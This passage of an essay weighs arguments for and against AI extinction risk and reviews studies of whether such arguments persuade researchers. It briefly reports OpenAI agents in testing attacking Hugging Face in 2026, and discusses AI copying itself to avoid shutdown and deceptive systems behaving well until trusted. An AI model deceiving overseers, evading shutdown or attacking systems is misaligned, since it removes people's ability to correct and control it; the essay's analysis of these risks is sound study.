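Mitchell seemed to want a mathematical model of the risk, tested against data. The writer answers with a fleet of alien spaceships that astronomers can see approaching. Nobody would call that danger negligible, even though nobody could supply a tested model of what the aliens would do. The comparison is good but limited, because Mitchell could reply that she sees no comparable evidence of an approaching danger from AI.

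Bengio's FAQ handles these confusions better than the debate did. People can use its poll to show which step of the argument they doubt, which they can't do by voting on a single motion.

### LeCun's "silent majority"

In October 2023, LeCun wrote on Facebook that a "silent majority" of AI scientists and engineers needed to speak up. He meant those who didn't believe in extinction scenarios, or who believed that humans could make AI powerful, reliable and safe and open-source platforms were the best way to do it. Bengio replied to the post part by part in the comments. The Peak's *The Godfathers of AI can’t agree on how dangerous it is* described the exchange as a rare case of intelligent debate in a Facebook comments section.

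Bengio replied in writing to a list of claims that LeCun had written himself. He said that prudence, not belief, mattered in considering extinction scenarios, and that neither LeCun nor anyone else had given him a credible argument that people would be safe with powerful unaligned AI. He agreed that people could make AI safe, but said that the world was investing 50 to 100 times more in making AI capable than in safety and governance. "Please realize what you are doing," he wrote. He compared LeCun's view on open source to the argument that everyone should be allowed to own a machine gun, an argument he remembered LeCun rejecting.

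Bengio was most persuasive about investment, because he accepted LeCun's premise that engineers will make AI safe and replied that somebody has to pay them to do it. He gave no source for his ratio, but his argument would hold even if the ratio were much smaller. The machine gun is a poor comparison because a gun has few uses, whereas most people who download a model want to do something harmless with it.

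LeCun's appeal also shows why skeptics are hard to answer as a group. He joined his first two descriptions with "or", so the majority he appealed to could include both people who thought extinction by AI was a fantasy and people who thought it was a real problem that engineers would solve. Their views might have been inconsistent, like those of Bengio's imagined skeptic.

### Plants, farmers and checkpoints

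Three people at Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded, wrote *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* with Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google. They accepted for the sake of argument that superintelligence was possible, and asked what would have to happen before it could kill everyone.

Richards and colleagues write that one species drives another extinct by competing for its resources, hunting it or changing its environment, and that superior intelligence isn't the main factor. In the Late Devonian period, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and probably helped to wipe out three-quarters of all species, many of them more intelligent than plants.

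They then argue that AI can do none of these things by itself. People supply its electricity, chips and cables, so it isn't competing with us. It can't hunt us unless we give it weapons, and its effect on the climate depends on how many data centers we build. To manage without us, it would need fully automated mines, ships, power plants and chip factories. People would notice each step toward such an economy and could stop. In the meantime, a superintelligence would want to preserve humanity because it would need us, much as we need the plants that make our oxygen.

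The plants are a good answer to the claim that smarter species naturally kill off the others. But they also support Bengio's comparison with gorillas, in which the killing is a side effect, because the plants killed off other species without any intelligence or intentions.

The argument about dependence is stronger, and Bengio's lists contain no close match for it, the nearest being the FAQ's question about AI's lack of a body. A machine that can't repair its own power supply has a reason to keep people alive, but less reason to leave them in charge, just as farmers depend on their cows but still control them. Dependence also doesn't protect against a person who uses AI to kill, since that person may not care whether the AI survives.

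Richards and colleagues accept this last danger. They write that massive death from the misuse of AI is a real possibility, and list mass surveillance and the concentration of power among the risks that matter most. The four skeptics already believed in much of the risk of catastrophe, as Bengio broadly defines it, and their objection was to the word "extinction".

These skeptics also doubt that researchers really believe the warnings. They suggest that anyone who did would want to stop all AI research immediately or even bomb the data centers, and most AI researchers want neither. But a person can take a 5% risk seriously without wanting to bomb data centers. Many researchers also now favor a slowdown, so the behavior the skeptics pointed to has changed.

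### What a philosophical review concluded

In early 2025, Swoboda and colleagues looked for scholarly work that developed the skeptical case rigorously and found hardly any, though they named a 2022 paper by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon as an exception. They therefore reconstructed three popular arguments themselves and judged that none gave a compelling reason to pay less attention to existential risk.

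They found that the distraction argument lacked evidence. According to another argument, which they call the Argument from Human Frailty, AI could destroy us only through human failings such as carelessness, bias or malice. On this view, we already have good reasons to correct those failings, so we needn't spend much on studying takeovers by superintelligent machines.

Swoboda and colleagues reply that several groups of researchers could each act sensibly and still produce something dangerous when somebody combined their results. If a defender of the argument counts that as a human failing too, such as poor coordination, then every accident with any technology comes from a human failing, and we learn nothing about AI from the argument. We may also need to study the extreme scenarios to find out which failings matter most.

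The remaining argument, for which they cite Richards and his coauthors, is about checkpoints. They think people would have little chance of stopping a superintelligence once it existed, because it could make money on financial markets, break into weapons systems and copy itself before anyone tried to turn it off. They think intervening earlier is more promising, but only if people can recognize a dangerous system in advance and agree not to build it. When the Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month pause in 2023, no laboratory joined.

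OpenAI's slow response to its own agents in 2026 supports their doubt about recognition. Their case against the later checkpoints is weaker, because much of it follows from a definition. They define superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds people in virtually every area. If those areas include hacking, persuasion and planning, it will win any contest with us. But the definition doesn't address the skeptic's doubt that anybody could build such an intellect.

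### "AI as Normal Technology"

A few months later, Narayanan and Kapoor published a long essay arguing for that doubt. They call AI "normal" in the way electricity and the internet are, meaning that it may transform society, but over decades, and that people can stay in control of it.

"AI as Normal Technology" separates improvements in AI models from the products people build with them and from the use of those products. One example is a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help with early diagnosis. Mistakes like this make hospitals cautious, and new methods spread slowly wherever errors have serious consequences. Electricity took about 40 years to make factories much more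 productive because their owners first had to redesign them.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think the thing to worry about is power, the ability to change the world, rather than "intelligence". In their account, people lose control in two steps: AI gains power by becoming more capable, then uses that power in ways people can't correct. Researchers who fear superintelligence tend to assume that capable AI will become powerful, and try to give it good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep capable AI from gaining power, through audits, monitoring, automatic cutoffs and rules that give each system only the access it needs.

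Their essay meets several of Bengio's replies, although they didn't write it as an answer to him.

| Bengio's reply | Narayanan and Kapoor's position |
|---|---|
| AI that matches the best researchers could improve itself within months | Better models change little until people build products with them and adopt those products |
| Companies profit from risks whose harm falls on others | Agreed, but regulation has ended such races before, as in meatpacking and aviation |
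| A capable AI will find loopholes in its instructions | A system that reads instructions too literally will fail at minor tasks, so nobody will trust it with major ones |
| Good AIs may not stop an attack with a pathogen | Intervene where attackers buy materials and order genetic sequences |
| Some open weights will be too dangerous to publish | Restrictions concentrate power and make society less resilient |
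| Rival countries may race to build AI | Accidents mostly harm the country that allows them, so it has reason to regulate; the essay leaves out military AI |

They are most convincing about pathogens. A laboratory that screens its orders can stop an attack early, whichever AI the attacker used, while LeCun's spam filter has to recognize an attack as it happens. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, answering the journalist Derek Thompson, they acknowledge that attackers don't have to wait for organizations to adopt AI. Even if AI spreads slowly, as they argue, that doesn't protect against misuse, so they rely on better defenses.

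Narayanan and Kapoor's answer on loopholes looks weaker than it did in 2025. They imagine someone sending a robot to fetch paperclips "as quickly as possible". If the robot stole them, its owner would shut it down and redesign it. LeCun gave much the same answer about the coffee robot in 2019, but Narayanan and Kapoor add that a machine has to earn trust on small jobs first. A deceptive system could behave well until it had that trust, but they regard deception as an engineering problem, because developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI to catch it.

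Narayanan and Kapoor had written that AI's risks come mainly from its deployment, not its development. The OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a clear exception, because the agents were still in testing, the stage that is supposed to catch bad behavior before it does harm. The attack also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's remedies, since monitoring and tighter limits on access would probably have prevented most of the damage.

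"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could tell us whether it is. It compares the risk to that of the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further measurements ruled out an impact. But a speculative risk can still deserve urgent attention, as a 2% chance of an impact did. The astronomers could also wait safely for better data because they knew when the asteroid would arrive, and nobody knows when an AI catastrophe would come.

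Narayanan and Kapoor, in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, are franker about concentrated power than either Bengio or LeCun. They say that open models would help society cope with ordinary harms but might release an uncontrollable superintelligence, while restrictions would reduce that risk but make ordinary harms harder to cope with. They call this tension "inescapable" and don't expect a compromise to work. They choose openness because they think ordinary harms are much more likely.

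They also made two testable predictions, that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, argues that both predictions are failing. The persuasion prediction is hard to refute because it is narrow. An AI that raised more money for charity than any human wouldn't count against it, since people often give to charity willingly.

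Narayanan and Kapoor have engaged with their critics. In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project disputes six of their claims, including the idea of speculative risk, and thanks them for the effort they put into debates with its staff. But in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe the two sides as holding contradictory worldviews that each seem "tautological" to their holders. This may be why they didn't write a list of objections and replies, since they would gain little by correcting Bengio's answers one at a time if his basic picture of AI is wrong.

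*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) is closer to a conventional rebuttal, and examines each step of the argument for extinction. On self-improvement, it points out that no leading model had proposed, validated or put into use a fundamentally new design that its makers hadn't supplied. That is a reasonable objection to the idea of an AI that redesigns itself without help. It matters less to Bengio's argument about copied researchers, because ordinary improvements to existing designs could account for the speed-up that METR later estimated at Anthropic.

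### Why reasonable colleagues disagree

Bengio gave a partly psychological explanation for why the two sides made so little progress. In his August 2023 essay, he asked how rational colleagues who shared humanist values could disagree so strongly. He wrote that researchers want to believe their work does good and find it painful to think it might be destructive, so they look for reassuring arguments. He included himself among them, and asked people on both sides to examine the emotions behind their certainty.

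He also compared the disputants to machine learning models. Several models can fit the same data equally well and still make very different predictions about cases unlike any in the data. Nobody has lived with machines smarter than people, so experts who agree about everything they have seen can disagree completely about what comes next. He proposed giving some weight to every view that fits the facts and committing fully to none. He thought this ruled out both being certain of doom and dismissing other people's fears as science fiction.

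Bengio's best example comes from physics. In 1939, Enrico Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at about 10% and thought the cautious response was to play it down. Leo Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and prepare. They could agree about the probability and still disagree about what caution required. This kind of disagreement explains much of the quarrel over AI, and neither side has to be biased for it to arise. The example also favors Bengio's side, because Szilard turned out to be right.

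Skeptics have attributed biases to the other side. Richards and colleagues suggest that people who see evolution as a contest between species may do so because of "patriarchal assumptions" and our history as primates. Timnit Gebru criticized converted researchers more directly. According to Swoboda and colleagues, she questioned the credibility of people who had praised AI's potential and then started to warn about it.

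Gebru's suspicion makes sense for executives who warn about AI while selling it. It fits Bengio less well, because his warnings cast doubt on his own life's work. Dismissing people because they changed their minds would also mean dismissing those who were persuaded by evidence.

The most common charge is still that the warnings serve the companies' interests. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, answers it by citing the 2024 edition of the AI Impacts survey. Grace and colleagues questioned 1,580 researchers for that edition, most of them academics with no ties to a company. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. This is good evidence against a corporate plot, though academics can also have biases.

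### Pinker and Alexander

The most direct written answer from a well-known skeptic came in autumn 2026 and involved Steven Pinker, a cognitive psychologist, and Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*. Neither is a deep learning researcher. Pinker had dismissed AI doom in his book *Enlightenment Now*. His advice about a malevolent, all-powerful computer was "don't build one", which is almost word for word what the skeptic says in Bengio's FAQ.

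On 20 September, Alexander complained on X that Pinker had called people like him "paranoid and preposterous", and challenged him to a public debate. Six days later, Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*. He called such debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool", because they reduce a complicated question to two sides, reward clever insults and depend on who buys tickets. The Munk Debate is decent evidence for this view. Pinker apologized for any offense and set out his arguments in writing instead.

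In October, Alexander (2026) quoted Pinker's four arguments in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* and promised to answer them in order. The first was that intelligence isn't a single quantity that rises from animals to people to superintelligence. Pinker argued that every intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

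Alexander replied that GPT-6 is clearly more intelligent than GPT-3, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent still, and that at some point a model will surpass humans. He reminded Pinker of a debate in 2022, when language models couldn't work out how many trophies were on a table after someone added one to the two already there. Alexander, unlike Pinker, had expected larger models to get this right, and GPT-4 did so easily. Alexander added that the AI models that translate best also tend to be the best at writing sonnets and predicting political events, so it makes sense to speak of general ability.

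Because Pinker's words and record were both in writing, Alexander could cite a specific prediction that Pinker got wrong. Bengio had invented his skeptic, so he had no failed prediction to cite. Pinker's error shows that he underestimated what AI could do, but it doesn't show how far a very intelligent system could get without slow experiments in the real world. Narayanan and Kapoor think such experiments will hold AI back for a long time.

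Naming an opponent also made the argument more personal. Alexander wrote that Pinker's public writing on AI had been "dishonorable", and that he hadn't proposed the debate in order to seek truth. Both men spent part of their letters on who had insulted whom. Bengio avoided such a quarrel by answering an anonymous skeptic.

Pinker's long reply of 23 November opens with *AI 2027*, a scenario Alexander helped write, in which an AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. It was a fair choice against Alexander, who has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three. But a detailed scenario, like the book that Barnett and colleagues chose to criticize, gives a critic many specific claims to attack. Bengio's claim that a catastrophe *could* happen is harder to refute and less interesting to criticize.

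In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire written in Rand's voice, Robbins (2026) found "more evasion than quarrel" in the exchange. According to the satire, Pinker and Alexander agree that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it, and they differ only about what kind of thing AI is.

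## Whether such texts change researchers' minds

Nobody seems to have tested whether reading Bengio's replies changes a skeptic's mind. Reading Russell in 2019 didn't change Bengio's own mind, which gives some reason for doubt. But Russell's argument may still have mattered, because without it Bengio might have found ChatGPT merely impressive.

The closest evidence comes from studies of other texts, and of conversations between people who disagree.

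### Which introductions researchers liked

In 2022, before Bengio had published either reply, Vael Gates and Collin Burns ran a small pilot study in which machine learning researchers rated eight introductions to AI safety. They chose the researchers at random from those who had published at three leading conferences in 2021. The same people read all eight pieces, and about 28 rated each one from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative they found it.

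"More Is Different for AI", a series of blog posts by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, came first on all three questions. When Gates and Burns combined the scores, Gates's recorded talk and Bowman's essay for language researchers came next, followed by Schulman's dialogue and a short piece by Stuart Russell. A talk by Paul Christiano did less well. Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith ranked lowest, and they were probably the most direct about the danger of extinction.

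In their comments, readers asked to hear from AI researchers and disliked philosophical approaches. They also objected to the emphasis on fear and existential risk, and wanted less speculation and more data.

The ratings measure whether researchers approved of a piece, not whether it persuaded them. Steinhardt's winning posts barely mention alignment and make no explicit claim about extinction, so a researcher could give them top marks without having considered whether AI might kill everyone. Gates and Burns didn't ask how much each piece changed readers' estimates of the risk, which a skeptic would want to know.

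The complaints may also be partly about status. Readers can find the same idea insightful from a respected colleague and speculative from a stranger. Bengio would satisfy the request for an AI researcher better than almost anyone. But like the pieces that readers disliked, his replies are about catastrophe and, in 2023 and 2024, had to rely largely on thought experiments. Schulman's dialogue, which was closest in form to the FAQ, ranked in the middle of the eight. Readers agreed with it about as much as with Bowman's essay but found it less informative.

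### Ninety-seven interviews

Gates had also interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022, nearly all chosen from people who had submitted papers to two leading conferences. Gates asked what they thought of the arguments that highly intelligent systems would fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended and that such systems would have a reason to avoid being shut off.

Opinion was divided on both. Some researchers said that ordinary progress in AI would solve alignment, some that developers would test systems before releasing them, and some that nobody would design the objective so badly. These objections closely match those in Bengio's lists, though the researchers made them to somebody else, a year before Bengio attributed them to an imagined skeptic.

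Gates wrote to 86 participants again five to six months later, and 82 replied. Gates reported that 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work.

So many people replied that a few enthusiasts can't account for the result, and neither can ChatGPT, which OpenAI hadn't released yet. But the question allowed only yes or no, and the answers don't show which way a person's beliefs had moved or how far. Someone who left the interview more certain that the worry was silly could truthfully have answered yes. The participants were also replying to their interviewer, whose sympathies they could probably guess, and Gates had no comparison group of researchers who had talked about something else.

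The transcripts are better evidence of what changed, at least on timing. Thirty people said at some point that AGI would never happen, and nine of them also estimated when it might. In the four cases Gates's team checked, the estimate came later in the conversation, which suggests that the person had reconsidered.

An interviewer can find out which objection somebody holds and spend the whole hour on it, while Bengio had to guess his readers' objections when he wrote his FAQ. Readers can skip to the question that concerns them, but they can't tell Bengio if his answer doesn't address their objection.

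### Familiarity with the arguments

Field also asked the 111 AI experts in the 2025 survey how well they knew certain terms, including "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different goals tend to pursue the same intermediate goals. Of these experts, 63% had never heard of the term or had only heard of it.

Experts who knew more AI safety vocabulary were generally more concerned about AI risk. Among those who knew the term "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than people) at least fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off AIs that behave badly, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. If so, a long written reply like Bengio's is a sensible way to address it.

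The correlation doesn't show that the remedy works, because people may read about AI safety when they are already worried. The sample also included ten safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship program that supported the survey. They knew the terms and were worried, as one would expect given their career, and in a small sample they alone could account for much of the correlation.

The relationship is also weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. Field found a slightly stronger correlation, 0.28, between knowing about Markov random fields, a technical tool in machine learning, and thinking that AGI is too far away to worry about. Neither correlation shows that learning about the topic changes people's views on risk.

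### Five minutes of reading

The same survey contained an experiment, which is better evidence and the closest anyone seems to have come to testing a text like Bengio's on researchers. A computer randomly assigned each participant one of four short readings:

- an excerpt from Russell on alignment
- Bill Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an older warning mostly about other technologies
- an excerpt from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which describes a dramatic near future
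- a *WIRED* article about preventing the misuse of AI, which mentioned neither AGI nor extinction and served as the control

Participants rated nine statements before and after reading, including "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Afterward they were slightly more concerned on average, but Field couldn't distinguish the change from chance. People who read Aschenbrenner responded much like those who read *WIRED*. Readers found Russell's excerpt the most convincing, but it didn't clearly change their beliefs, which illustrates the problem with the 2022 ratings. One participant complained that a reading contained "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

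Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 for each reading. A sample this small can reveal a dramatic change of mind, but could easily miss a shift of a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, roughly the effect that Hoes and Gilardi's headlines had on the public. The readings also took less than five minutes. Bengio's 2024 essay takes far longer to read and, unlike these excerpts, answers objections.

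The March 2026 event at Harvard had a clearer effect, though mostly on people outside the field. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on why superintelligence could cause extinction, then answered counterarguments from a moderator and questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares 89 people's survey answers from before and after the event. Their average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

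Most of that rise came from people who knew little or a moderate amount about the subject. Of the 15 who had heard a little about it, nine raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Ten people are too few to establish that experts react differently. Soares is also a coauthor of the study, and he and his colleague measured opinions immediately after the talk, when people may have felt some pressure to agree. But if newcomers are easier to persuade, Bowman chose an easier audience than Bengio did.

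### Eight weeks of argument

The most thorough attempt to resolve this disagreement took place in April and May 2023, just before Bengio published the FAQ. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe an "adversarial collaboration", in which people who disagree work together to find out why. They recruited 11 people who were very concerned about AI and 11 skeptics. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, and the other two were experts in relevant fields.

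The skeptics began by reading a long series of essays on AI risk by Holden Karnofsky, then of Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. Over eight weeks, the participants wrote out the reasons for their forecasts and argued on an online forum. Every two weeks they also had a video call with someone from the other side, and each had to summarize the other's view. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

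The researchers asked for the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Mean at the start | Mean at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The skeptics' estimates barely changed, and whether they rose or fell depends on which average one uses. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. But three of those six attributed this to the public and political reaction to AI that spring, so the skeptics' arguments may have had little effect on them.

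At the end, each side listed the other's best arguments in much the same terms the other had used, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result. This counts against Field's suggestion that skeptics mainly need to learn the arguments, at least for people as diligent as these. It is weaker evidence about deep learning researchers, because most of the skeptics were generalists and Rosenberg and colleagues had selected both groups for disagreeing strongly.

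Failing to change an opponent's mind is also fairly common. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, scholars looked back on adversarial collaborations they had taken part in. About 34% reported that somebody's beliefs had changed, 24% said that nobody's had, and 41% said it was complicated.

### What they still disagreed about

Both groups thought AI would probably surpass people at nearly all economically important cognitive work by 2100, with a median estimate of 90% among the skeptics and 88% among the concerned participants. Most of these skeptics would therefore not have needed Bengio's arguments that human-level AI is possible.

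The concerned group and the skeptics disagreed much more about what would happen afterward. When asked when AI would displace people as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group gave a median date of 2045 and the skeptics gave 2450. The skeptics also thought that AI was less likely to develop goals that led to extinction, that killing everyone would be very hard even for an advanced AI, and that society would respond to the danger in time.

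The two groups' forecasts reflected different habits of thought. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, which the skeptics doubted were much use for prediction. This is a serious problem for a written reply like Bengio's, which consists mostly of such arguments. Adding another careful step may make an argument less convincing to a skeptic who distrusts long ones.

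Demonstrations were more promising. The median skeptic expected to put the risk at 1% if METR or a similar group found by 2030 that AI outside the laboratory could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. That was ten times what the estimate would be otherwise, though the skeptics thought such a finding very unlikely. OpenAI's agents came closer to these abilities in July 2026 than anything had in 2023, but people could still switch them off.

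Each group would also learn a lot from seeing its own peers change their minds. The skeptics cared much less about the other side's experts. Seven of the nine who answered said their estimates wouldn't change even if several well-known alignment researchers became half as worried. This may be the best argument for Bengio's approach, because deep learning researchers might count him as one of their own. If so, news of his conversion may have influenced them more than anything he wrote afterward.

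Skeptics may support action without changing their estimates of the risk. Some of the skeptics thought their own estimates were worryingly high. One wrote that governments should respond the same way whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying is 1% or 25%.

### Movement without a text

Forecasters have since changed their minds about AI without anyone giving them an essay to read. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares a panel's estimates, made nine months apart, of how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale with electricity at level 8. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between them roughly halved.

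This question was about AI's importance, whether good or bad. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about harm, specifically the chance that AI would cause an event by 2050 that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster said 70% and the median expert 62%. An event that kills 50 people is far short of extinction, so this doesn't show that the two groups now agree about extinction risk. But it is no longer true that superforecasters are less worried than experts about every kind of harm from AI.

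### A proper test

The poll in Bengio's FAQ has some of what a good experiment needs, but it has no comparison group and no way to tell whether readers found the argument convincing or merely deferred to a famous author.

In a better test, researchers who have published at the main AI conferences would first say which objections they hold and how strongly. Each would then read one of four texts, assigned at random: Bengio's reply to their strongest objection, the same reply without his name, his reply to an objection they don't hold, or an article of similar length on an unrelated subject.

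If the argument itself persuades readers, they should lose more confidence in the objection it answers than in the others, whether or not they see Bengio's name. If their confidence in all the objections falls together, and only when they see his name, they are probably deferring to him. The researchers should ask again after six months and record whether anyone has changed what they work on as well as what they believe.

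Such a study would need roughly 1,440 people, or 360 in each group, to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, if opinions vary as much as they did in Field's survey. Using the ratings from before the reading would reduce that number. Grace and colleagues' survey shows that a study can reach enough researchers, although a long essay would put many of them off. Skeptics who stop reading in irritation would have to stay in the results, because dropping them would make the reply look more persuasive than it was.

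The experiment should also give some people a skeptical text, such as "AI as Normal Technology". If readers move toward the view of whichever author they have just read, they may just be suggestible, and a shift toward Bengio's view would be weak evidence that his arguments are convincing.
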